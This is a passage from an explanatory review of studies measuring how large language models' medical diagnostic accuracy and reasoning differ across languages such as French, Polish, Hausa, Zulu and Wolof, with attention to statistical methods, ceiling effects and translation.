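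None of these corrections removes the noise in the shared English score, which shifts the measured gap between English and every other language at once. Repeating the English run helps guard against this and takes little extra work.

### French and English: 180 vignettes

*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) compared five models in French and English. Two physicians used current guidelines, teaching materials and real consultations to write 180 vignettes in French, covering 16 specialties. They then translated the vignettes into English and checked each other's translations.

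Each model received each vignette once in each language and had to give a diagnosis and explain its reasoning. The instructions were in English both times and differed only in the language they specified for the answer, so the results don't cover users who type everything in French.

The physicians rated every answer on an 18-point scale. They gave up to five points for extracting and interpreting the findings, four for logical structure, three for the accuracy of any outside medical knowledge, three for the final diagnosis, two for expression and one for considering other diagnoses.

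To estimate the effect of language, the researchers used a linear mixed model, a statistical method that divides each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + language + vignette + rater + remainder

An easy vignette or a generous rater raises the English and French ratings alike. The method estimates these influences separately, so it compares the languages within the same vignettes and raters. The researchers fitted it once for each language model and applied a Bonferroni correction for the five tests.

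The last three columns come from a second analysis, which averaged the two physicians' ratings for each answer and counted the vignettes on which each language scored higher.

| Model | English minus French, points | 95% interval | English higher | French higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.91 | 0.66 to 1.17 | 112 | 41 | 27 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.28 to 1.28 | 99 | 58 | 23 |
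| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.73 | 102 | 44 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.64 | 96 | 57 | 27 |
| o3 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.27 | 65 | 62 | 53 |

Four of the five models did significantly better in English, by 2% to 5% of the scale. OpenAI's o3, which was the best of the five but has since been superseded, showed no overall difference.

The mixed model has no separate term for each answer, so it treats two ratings of the same answer as more independent than they are. This can make the intervals too narrow. The second analysis avoids this problem, and the same four gaps remained significant.

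Poor translation probably does not explain the English advantage, because the English texts were the translations. Rater bias is harder to rule out, because the physicians could see which language each answer was in, and two doctors working in France may notice clumsy French more easily than clumsy English.

The gaps between languages were clearer in the reasoning than in the diagnosis. GPT-4 Turbo earned the point for considering other diagnoses in 78% of English ratings and 65% of French ones. For the final diagnosis, only Llama had a significant gap (0.11 points out of three), and it was no longer significant in the second analysis.

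### Is o3 equally good in French?

The narrow interval for o3 is better evidence than a nonsignificant difference alone, because it excludes an English advantage of more than 0.27 points, and the estimated gap for every other model was larger than that. But the interval describes the ratings, which may not reflect real differences between the answers.

The main problem is a ceiling effect, in which answers score so close to the maximum that the scale can't separate good from better. The physicians gave o3 the full 18 points in 212 of 360 English ratings and 207 of 360 French ones. An English answer could therefore be better than its French counterpart even when both received 18.

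The raters also agreed poorly on o3's answers. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters give identical scores and near 0 when their disagreements are much larger than the differences between answers. The correlation was 0.22 for o3's English answers and 0.15 for its French ones, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for BioMistral, a much weaker model.

Agreement was low partly because o3's scores were near the maximum and hardly varied. Random disagreement would widen the interval without biasing the average. But on the interpretation of findings, the criterion worth the most points, the two physicians agreed about o3 no better than chance. If they didn't reliably notice the same faults, the scores would barely reflect a difference in such faults between the languages.

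The overall result also hides differences in opposite directions. o3 scored slightly higher in English for expression and outside knowledge, and these differences were statistically significant. It scored slightly higher in French for logical structure, but that difference could easily be chance.

In an exploratory analysis of 14 vignettes that required step-by-step exclusion of diagnoses, o3 scored 0.89 points higher in English, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.017. That correction covers the five models but not the five types of reasoning examined. Correcting for all 25 tests would raise the value to 0.086, so the gap justifies testing more such vignettes but does not establish a language effect.

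Harder vignettes would reduce the ceiling effect. Researchers could also use a positive control, a comparison with a known difference, to check whether the raters would notice a real decline. For o3, the team could delete an important alternative diagnosis from some of the English answers and mix these in with the rest. If the altered answers didn't score lower, equal scores in French and English would be weak evidence that the answers were equally good. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation method that included such controls, along with a comparison of two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists.

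### Polish and English: 30 vignettes

*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) used fewer vignettes but a more specific scoring system. Three physicians selected 30 vignettes, all based on real patients, from 54 candidates, leaving out cases that seemed too simple or too rare. The team kept the vignettes unpublished so that they could not have been in any model's training data.

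Professionals back-translated both the cases and the instructions to check that the Polish and English versions matched. Back-translation can miss literal errors, but every model received the same texts, so a translation error alone can't explain why some models had large gaps and others had none. Such an error might still affect a weak model more than a strong one.

Six models each answered every vignette once in each language, producing 360 answers. Each answer listed three possible diagnoses, and each diagnosis could earn up to seven points for its plausibility, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed tests. The final diagnosis was worth two more points and the decision about hospital admission one, for a maximum of 24. Two physicians scored every answer, giving 720 ratings, and a third physician settled the 18 largest disagreements.

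| Model | English minus Polish, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.73 | 4.69 to 8.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.97 | 2.92 to 7.01 |
| Meditron3 70B | 4.57 | 2.52 to 6.61 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 2.78 | 0.74 to 4.83 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.35 | −1.70 to 2.40 |
| GPT-5 | −0.02 | −2.06 to 2.03 |

The first four gaps remained significant after Holm's correction. Qwen2.5's gap was nearly as large as the seven points available for one complete diagnosis. Bielik, a model built for Polish, did no better in Polish than in English.

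The physicians agreed very closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97. Their scoring sheets listed the acceptable diagnoses, evidence and tests for each case, which left less to judgement than the French study's criteria. But the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. The Polish figure covers strong and weak models together, and raters can easily agree that GPT-5's answers are better than Bielik's. Bazoge and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each model, which makes high agreement harder to reach.

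The researchers ran GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 a second time because they had not set the temperature of either model to 0. Llama's average score rose from 17.0 to 17.3 in English and fell from 12.0 to 11.5 in Polish, so the gap between the two languages grew from 5.0 to 5.8 points. A shift of that size would not affect the conclusion about Llama, but it could hide or create a small gap in another model.

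Thirty vignettes are too few to detect any but large differences in yes-or-no outcomes. Qwen2.5 made the right decision about hospital admission in 28 English cases and 23 Polish ones, but this gap of 17 points was not significant and could not have been. Even if five cases had been right only in English and none only in Polish, the exact *p*-value would be 0.0625. With Holm's correction for six models, at least eight cases would have to differ in the same direction, a gap of 27 points, before any model's result could be significant.

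Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues acknowledge this lack of power. The low power also complicates their conclusion, similar to that of Bazoge and colleagues, that language affects reasoning more than the final diagnosis. A 24-point score can register small changes that a right-or-wrong diagnosis would miss.

### Showing that two languages are equivalent

"No significant difference" can mean that two languages give nearly the same results or that the study was too small to detect a difference. GPT-5's estimated gap was almost exactly zero, but its confidence interval includes a two-point advantage for either language. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, and the whole interval has to lie within that margin.

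The table applies an invented margin of 5% of the scale, which is 0.9 points in the French study and 1.2 in the Polish one. Neither team chose a margin in advance, so the table only illustrates the method.

| Model and study | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, French | −0.12 to 0.27 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, French | 0.10 to 0.64 | Yes | Yes |
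| GPT-5, Polish | −2.06 to 2.03 | No | Unclear |
| Qwen2.5, Polish | 4.69 to 8.78 | Yes | No |

DeepSeek-R1's gap is probably real but small. GPT-5's gap is unknown, and narrowing its interval enough to fit within the margin would take about 90 vignettes, or more if the estimate moved away from zero. The ceiling effect still applies to o3, since any two languages would look equivalent on a test so easy that every answer gets full marks.

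In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) used a full equivalence test to examine whether a patient's register, or manner of speaking, changes a model's diagnosis. Xia rewrote 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in six registers, including very polite, anxious and dialectal versions, while keeping the medical facts the same. Eight models answered each version three times in Chinese and three times in English, giving 115,200 answers.

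The three repeats showed how much the answers varied by chance. Even at temperature 0, GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in only 95% of cases, and GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 80%. Three weaker models were so inconsistent that Xia left them out of the main analysis.

Xia set margins of 3 percentage points for accuracy and 0.05 for the similarity between answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the register reduced similarity by 0.004 to 0.016 more than rerunning the model did. All five intervals were inside the margin, although three excluded zero. The interval for the anxious version, for instance, was −0.027 to −0.005, so the effect was statistically detectable but smaller than the margin.

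The accuracy results are less conclusive than the paper's title. Every estimated difference was below 3 points, but in five combinations of model and register the interval extended past the margin, by up to 1.8 points, so equivalence is unproven there by the study's own rule. Xia argues that these results are better judged by the size of the estimates.

The similarity margin is also hard to interpret medically. The measure counts shared words or pairs of characters, so a missing "not" would barely change the score, as with BLEU. Xia justifies the margin of 0.05 as about three times the width of the confidence interval for the noise, but that width depends on the number of cases, not on how much change would harm a patient.

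The study does not show that the models perform equally well in Chinese and English. Xia used a different rule for marking diagnoses in each language and warns against comparing the two accuracy scores directly. A test of equivalence would need the same paired design and repeated runs, one marking standard for both languages, and clinicians' prior agreement on the largest difference that would still count as equivalent.

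### Rankings after professional translation

Some researchers ask only whether the best model in one language is also the best in another. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs*, using six models and a Chinese benchmark of 2,069 open-ended questions. Professional medical translators put 210 randomly chosen questions into English, and the team graded the models' answers with the same criteria.

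The rankings in the two languages were similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. This measure is

ρ = 1 − 6*D* / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

where *m* is the number of models and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Here *D* is 4. Kendall's tau was 0.73, which means that 13 of the 15 pairs of models kept their order. Together, the two figures show that two separate pairs of neighbouring models swapped places and the other two models kept their ranks.

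Six models provide little evidence about rankings in general. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would occur in 12 of the 720 possible orders, or 1.7% of the time. But a model's ranks in Chinese and English are expected to be related, so it is more useful to estimate how closely the rankings agree. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.99. One more swap between neighbouring models would lower Kendall's tau from 0.73 to 0.60.

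The models' ranking is also more likely to stay the same across languages when one model is far ahead. MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, led the second-best model by about 15 points on the full Chinese benchmark. Its scores fell in English, but it still led by about 10%. Wang and colleagues conclude that its lead does not come mainly from an advantage in Chinese, which is reasonable for these questions. However, at least one author is affiliated with Medlinker, which developed MedGPT, so an independent replication would be valuable.

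Even a perfect correlation between the rankings would leave the size of the language gap unknown.

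## How much performance differs between languages

Measured language gaps range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points, and they depend on the model as much as on the language. In August 2026, *HealMed* reported results for 14 models on 600 multiple-choice and inference items in each of nine languages. For the five proprietary models, whose weights are private, mean accuracy across six datasets was 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the three lower-resource languages (Thai, Swahili and Zulu) than in the six higher-resource ones. For three models with extra medical training, it was 13.6 to 20.8 points lower.

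The table shows seven of the models. The scores for single languages are averages of the published results for the six datasets.

| Model | Released | English, % | Thai, % | Swahili, % | Zulu, % | Higher minus lower, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 78.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 78.6 | 3.8 |
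| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 70.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 49.8 | 9.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | May 2025 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 60.7 | 41.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 45.3 | 25.7 | 26.8 |

Across all 14 models, accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English. It was 6.1 points lower in Japanese, 6.5 in Chinese and 5.9 in Thai, although the benchmark groups Thai with Swahili and Zulu, where the losses were much larger (15.4 and 28.9 points).

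Hardly any of the models performed close to the Zulu average. The five proprietary models lost about 9 points in Zulu on average, and the other nine lost about 40.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the newest model tested but had the largest gap of the five proprietary models. OpenAI's o4-mini, released 14 months earlier, had a gap of 3.7 points. The ranking of these five is uncertain because each model answered each question only once. Their developers have since released newer models.

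### Equal averages, different gaps

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, open models from Google and Alibaba, have almost the same average over the nine languages, at 65.3% and 65.0%. But Qwen2.5 scored 6 points higher than Gemma in English and 5 points higher in Thai, while Gemma scored 16 points higher in Swahili and 24 points higher in Zulu. On these results, Qwen2.5 is the better choice for a clinic in Bangkok and Gemma is the better choice for one in Durban, which the overall average doesn't show.

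Some of Qwen2.5's Zulu scores are suspiciously low. On HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish specialist examinations, it answered only 9% correctly in Zulu, while guessing would give at least 20%. The HealMed team limited each answer to 32 tokens, or about two dozen English words at most, which may have cut off some answers before the model gave the letter of its choice, as in the Swiss examination study.

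HealMed's Zulu scores on HeadQA can be checked against GlobMed, in which Yang and colleagues tested 56 models in 12 languages, with five runs per question. GlobMed included many more HeadQA questions than HealMed. HealMed took its Zulu items from GlobMed's translations, and its reviewers changed only 1.1% of the words, so the two studies' Zulu scores on HeadQA should be similar.

| Model | HealMed, 75 questions, % correct | GlobMed, five runs, % correct |
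|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | 41.3 | 29.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 40.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.3 | 44.0 |

On 75 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is enough to explain most of the differences in the table, but not the 26-point difference for MedGemma or the 35-point difference for Qwen2.5. Corrections to one word in a hundred are unlikely to explain those two either. The most likely cause is that the two teams ran the models and read their answers differently.

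The measured gap between languages differs considerably between studies. Qwen2.5 scored 71 points lower in Zulu than in English on HealMed's HeadQA questions, and 42 points lower on GlobMed's. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical version of Qwen2.5, did far better than Qwen2.5 in one study and far worse in the other. Very low scores in Zulu are therefore a poor measure of how much medicine a model knows in Zulu.

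### From Swahili to Wolof

GlobMed also includes Yoruba and Wolof, two West African languages. These are its HeadQA scores for six models, in percent:

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 90.4 | 86.7 | 79.6 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini | 90.3 | 86.7 | 82.5 | 76.1 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 69.8 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.7 | 77.1 | 64.7 | 58.5 | 51.1 |
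| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.7 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 45.1 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3 | 37.1 | 14.4 | 19.8 | 23.7 |

o4-mini's score fell by 8 points in Zulu and 43 in Wolof, so a good result in one African language is weak evidence of a good result in another. No expert rated the Wolof text, so faulty translation might explain some of the drop in that language. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78.5% on the same Wolof questions in one run, so most of them must still have been answerable. The difference of about 31 points between Gemini and o4-mini comes from the models or from the way they gave their answers.

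Translation seems to affect the smaller gaps between higher-resource languages. When Yang and colleagues used datasets originally written in English, most models did significantly worse in nearly every other language. With datasets originally written in Spanish, the differences between Spanish and the other higher-resource languages were much smaller. If English ability were the only cause, the original language of the questions wouldn't matter. But the Spanish datasets also cover different material, so translation may not be the whole explanation.

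The significance tests in that comparison are very sensitive because they compare averages from five runs on the same questions, and a model's average barely changes from run to run. A one-point gap can therefore be highly statistically significant but have no practical importance.

### Free-text answers and refusals

HealMed also tested ten of the models on free-text questions, with GPT-5.5 rating the answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was lower than in English by 0.36 points in Thai, 0.94 in Swahili and 1.26 in Zulu. GPT-5.5 gave an overall rating below 3 to 10% of the answers in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu.

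Most of the problems the grader flagged were in the language of the answers. It found faulty medical terms in 50% of Swahili answers and 64% of Zulu answers, and serious fluency problems in 40% and 53%. Low safety ratings were less common, at 17% and 23%.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did not do worse in the lower-resource languages. Averaged over the three datasets, both scored higher in Zulu than in English (4.23 versus 4.10 for GPT-5.4, and 3.98 versus 3.74 for Gemini). Either model is unlikely to give better medical advice in Zulu. The instructions asked for only the answer, and the models may have followed them more strictly in English, which could have lowered their English scores. GPT-5.5 may also have rated Zulu answers more leniently, and the team did not check its Zulu ratings against clinicians' ratings.

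Qwen2.5 72B scored 1.35 points lower in the lower-resource languages than in the higher-resource ones, and the three medical models scored 0.50 to 1.38 points lower. A lenient grader would have helped these weaker models too, so the drops are probably real.

Refusals explain almost none of the performance differences between languages. The team counted explicit refusals for four proprietary models, each given 400 free-text questions per language. GPT-4o, an older model, refused six questions in Swahili and eight in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused two questions across all nine languages, o4-mini one and Gemini 3 Flash none. The count does not cover the open models, which had the largest performance losses.

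### Two benchmarks with a different design

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages on qualities such as honesty, fairness and resistance to harmful requests. GPT-4o wrote most of the questions from US government health pages that have professional translations. The study sorted the languages into a high-resource group of eight, a middle group (Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali) and a low-resource group (Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali).

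Some losses were severe. In one test, the models were supposed to flag uncertain answers. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did so in 91% of cases in the middle group of languages but only 25% in the low-resource group.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that performance is best in the high-resource group and worst in the low-resource group, but several of their results don't follow that order. In a test of gender stereotypes, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled blanks with gender-neutral words 57% of the time in the high-resource group, 84% in the middle group and 53% in the low-resource group. This measure partly reflects grammar, because Bengali uses the same pronouns for men and women.

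Qwen2 1.5B, a very small model, resisted 45% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 70% in the low-resource ones. The model is unlikely to have had better safety training in Hausa than in English. The automated grader could only classify answers as safe or unsafe, so it would probably count a garbled reply as safe if it contained no harmful advice.

BRIDGE, the benchmark of real clinical text in nine languages, appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering in 2026. According to *HealMed*, it combines 87 tasks from 59 datasets. Because the text is real, BRIDGE is a better test of whether a model can handle abbreviations and untidy hospital notes. But its tasks differ between languages, so its scores do not measure how much a model's performance depends on the language.

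### Why ten languages gave similar results for rare diseases

Chimirri and colleagues found only small differences between languages when they tested GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B, a medical version of Llama 3.1, on 4,917 rare-disease cases. GPT-4o put the correct disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in the other nine languages. Meditron3 did so in 15.4% of cases in English and in 13.4% to 16.9% in the others. When a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top ten counted, Meditron3 did worst in English.

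The differences were statistically significant for both models, but with nearly 5,000 cases, even small differences can be significant. The percentages for GPT-4o exclude cases in which it gave no usable diagnosis, of which there was one in English and 247 in Japanese. If those cases count as failures, the Japanese score falls from 16.9% to 16.1%.

The choice of languages partly explains this result. The test included no lower-resource language, and strong models' performance usually drops little from one higher-resource language to another, as with GPT-5 in Polish.

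The templates matter too, because each case lists an average of 14 findings in technical terms, many of which look alike across European languages. "Arachnodactyly" (unusually long, thin fingers) is *Arachnodaktylie* in German and *aracnodactilia* in Spanish. The researchers also asked for the diagnosis in English, although a check of 100 cases in Italian, German and Spanish found no consistent effect of this choice.

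A real history needs far more interpretation than a template-built case. A mother might say that her son has always been the tallest in his class, that his glasses get thicker every year and that his uncle "just dropped dead" at 35. A doctor has to interpret this as tall stature, worsening short-sightedness and a possible family history of a torn aorta, and then think of Marfan syndrome. In a template-built case, someone has already done this interpretation, and the model has no irrelevant remarks, vague timing or contradictions to sort out.

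The difficulty of the cases may have narrowed the gaps further through a floor effect. GPT-4o failed to rank the correct disease first in about 80% of the English cases. If it can't recognise a disease in any language, that case adds nothing to the gap.

### Questions about medical images

Questions about medical images can show the effect of translating only part of a case, because the image stays the same in every language. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA*, asked five models about medical images in English and seven other languages. Google Translate produced the first draft of each translation, GPT-5.4 refined the medical terms, and medical and language experts reviewed the result.

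The two proprietary models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 76.0% in English and lost an average of at most 3.5 points in any other language. Three smaller open models averaged 62.3% in English and lost an average of up to 8.2 points. The table shows how the average over all five models varied between languages for each type of question.

| Task | Highest minus lowest language, points |
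|---|---|
| Say whether a finding is present | 5.7 |
| Describe a finding, such as its side or size | 8.1 |
| Compare images taken at different times | 5.2 |
| Combine an image with the patient's history | 8.1 |

Comparing images over time was the hardest task, with an average accuracy of 56%, but it had the smallest spread between languages. Language mattered more when the model had to use a written history. InternVL3.5, an open model, scored 57% on these questions in English and 40% in Arabic. This fits the idea that the gap between languages grows with the amount of text a model has to understand.

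The spread between languages was equally large for questions about describing a finding, but it is weaker evidence of a real difference between languages. The published percentages imply that there were only 118 of these questions, compared with 366 about whether a finding was present. In a smaller sample, chance alone tends to produce a larger gap between the best and worst of eight languages.

### Advice in Hausa

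Clinics without a reliable internet connection often cannot use the models with the smallest gaps between languages. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer and one Gemini model accessed over the internet. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in matched English and Hausa versions and based the correct answers on Nigeria's national guidelines.

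In one question, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether treatment can stop. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early can lead to drug-resistant disease. In another question, a child with malaria can no longer drink and needs urgent care. Two Hausa speakers independently scored each answer as correct (2), partly correct (1), wrong or missing (0) or harmful (−1).

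The five small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. MedGemma 4B timed out on most Hausa questions without returning anything. Llama 3.1 8B answered some Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. Missing answers and confident wrong answers are both failures, but a patient is more likely to act on a wrong answer given confidently.

One rater originally judged 38% of the small models' Hausa answers harmful, compared with 5% of their English answers. The two raters agreed poorly about harm, mainly because only one of them counted a garbled reply to an emergency as harmful. After the researchers set a common rule, the Hausa figure was 25%. Neither rater had clinical training, and the paper doesn't give the editions of the guidelines it used.

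Gemini scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in small models rather than in Hausa. But service errors removed many of Gemini's answers. Five small models answered 24 questions each, which accounts for 120 of the study's 128 answers. That leaves eight for Gemini, and the published averages fit only if four were in English, four were in Hausa and all eight were about tuberculosis.

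The large drop for the small models is convincing. The comparison with Gemini is based on four Hausa answers about one disease, so it does not show that a leading model gives safe advice in Hausa about malaria or sickle cell disease, but HealMed's Swahili and Zulu results for larger models make this plausible.

### Answers that agree and are wrong

A model can also get the same result in two languages because it fails in both. *HerHealthEval* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 540 messages about women's health in each of English, French and Arabic. The messages present 90 cases in six styles, such as clinical, indirect and worried. The model's tasks included deciding whether a case was routine or the woman should see a doctor.

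One version of the model, which had received extra training in all three languages, rated nearly every case routine, including about 173 of the 174 in which the woman should have seen a doctor. This is why its risk ratings on the French and Arabic messages agreed 99.1% of the time.

The cause was mislabelled training data. A program had labelled each training case by searching the answer for English words that suggest a consultation. It didn't find those words in the French and Arabic translations, so it labelled most of them routine. The researchers then copied each English label to both translations and retrained the model. The table shows the share of cases needing a doctor that each version of the model called routine.

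| Version | English, % | French, % | Arabic, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 72 | 63 | 64 |
| Trained with faulty labels | 71 | 99 | 99 |
| Trained with corrected labels | 59 | 57 | 56 |

The problem barely showed in overall accuracy. In French, accuracy fell only from 68.5% to 64.6% with the faulty labels, because most cases were routine and a model that classified every case as routine would score 64.4%.

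Before the extra training, the model missed more cases in English than in either of the other languages, so English isn't always the safest choice. But the test labels came from a keyword search and no clinician checked them, so faulty labels may partly explain the high rates of missed cases.

Correcting the labels did not fix every problem. The researchers deliberately made some English messages vague, and before training, the model recognised that important information was missing in 86% of them. Neither version trained in all three languages recognised this in any of the vague messages.

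### Training text and word pieces

The usual explanation for language gaps is that models are trained on much less text in some languages than in others. Yang and colleagues note that more than 92% of the training text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, came from English sources. Medical text in less represented languages is even scarcer, so a model may handle everyday Zulu even if its training text never included the Zulu words for a heart valve.

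The large losses in Zulu and Wolof fit this explanation, but the supply of text doesn't predict every result. Thai is a lower-resource language on the usual scale and Japanese is in the highest class, but their average losses were about the same. In the image study, the average score in Thai, Arabic and Bulgarian was only one point lower than in Chinese, Spanish, French and Japanese.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence than comparisons between languages. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on GlobMed's translated medical questions, its average accuracy across 12 languages rose from 43.8% to 62.2%, with especially large gains in the lower-resource languages. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, because the training and test questions came from the same collections. The team could estimate how much by training another copy on the same questions in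 English only and comparing the two models' gains in Zulu.

Another possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model processes. It usually keeps common English words whole but may break a Zulu word into many fragments with little meaning of their own. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes languages like Zulu harder for models to learn, though they did not test the idea. This splitting could also make a 32-token limit stricter in Zulu, since the same sentence would use more tokens.

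### Terminology

Unfamiliar terminology is a plausible cause because the automated grader found many faulty medical terms in Swahili and Zulu answers. But the models also lost many points on multiple-choice questions, where they only had to give a letter. If terminology is responsible there, the models must have trouble understanding the terms in the question.

The rare-disease results are consistent with this, since the gaps were small when experts had checked every term, but that study included no lower-resource language. A better test would add the English term in brackets after each medical term in the Zulu questions. If scores rose nearly to the English level, terminology would be the main problem, but if they hardly changed, the difficulty would lie in the rest of the sentence.

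### Reasoning in English

HuatuoGPT-o1 72B reasoned in English about Thai questions and mostly in Japanese about Japanese ones, but HealMed's grader gave its free-text answers almost identical ratings, 3.75 in Thai and 3.77 in Japanese. The ratings were this close even though a model that reasons in English about a Thai question has to translate both the question and its answer, and could lose details each time.

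Reasoning before answering, in whatever language, can narrow the gap between languages. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to write out its reasoning. On GlobMed's HeadQA questions, both models scored about 90% in English, but R1 scored 7 points higher than V3 in Swahili, 13 in Zulu and 15 in Wolof. Part of the reason is that English scores had less room to improve.

Reasoning doesn't narrow the gap with English for every language. In HealMed, turning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning mode reduced its gap between English and Swahili from 30 points to 16. Its gap between English and Zulu stayed at about 50, because accuracy rose by similar amounts in both languages. Extra reasoning may narrow the gap only when the model can already interpret enough of the question.

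### Model size and medical training

The clearest evidence on model size comes from comparing two versions of Llama 3.1. On GlobMed's HeadQA questions, the 8B version scored 37 points lower in Swahili than in English, while the 70B version scored 15 points lower. For Zulu, the gaps were 60 and 36 points. The 70B version scored higher in every language, and its lead was largest in the languages where the 8B version was weakest.

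Larger models do not always score higher. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B scored 69% on the same questions in Zulu, while Qwen2.5 72B, which is more than three times as large, scored 44%. The languages in the training data and the newer model's reasoning ability could both have contributed to this gap.

Medical training does not reliably help either. Most of it uses English text, and Gabriel and colleagues suggest that it may reduce a model's ability in other languages. The HealMed results seem to support this, since MedGemma 27B scored 6 points higher than Gemma 3 27B in English but 9 points lower in Zulu. However, Yang and colleagues found that MedGemma did better than Gemma in all 12 languages they tested. MedGemma's Zulu score in HealMed also includes 15% on one set of multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the problem was unusable answers more than a loss of ability in Zulu.

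Across all 12 languages in GlobMed, other medical models were less accurate than the general models they came from, in some cases by more than 20 points. The effect of medical training therefore depends on how developers carry it out.

### Knowledge that a model cannot reach

A model might lack a medical fact, or it might know the fact but fail to use it when the question is in another language. Wang and colleagues tried to correct the second problem without retraining. They gave a model the same image question in English and in another language, and recorded the list of numbers that represents the question inside the model. The difference between the two lists is

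shift = *h*ₑ − *h*ₗ

where *h*ₑ is the list for the English question and *h*ₗ is the list for the question in the other language. The researchers averaged these shifts over many questions, with further adjustments for features such as the part of the body. They then added the result to the model's internal numbers while it answered in the other language.

The method improved accuracy by up to 6.33% in tests of three models. It adds no medical facts to the model, so the improvement suggests that the model already had some of the knowledge but did not use it when answering questions in other languages.
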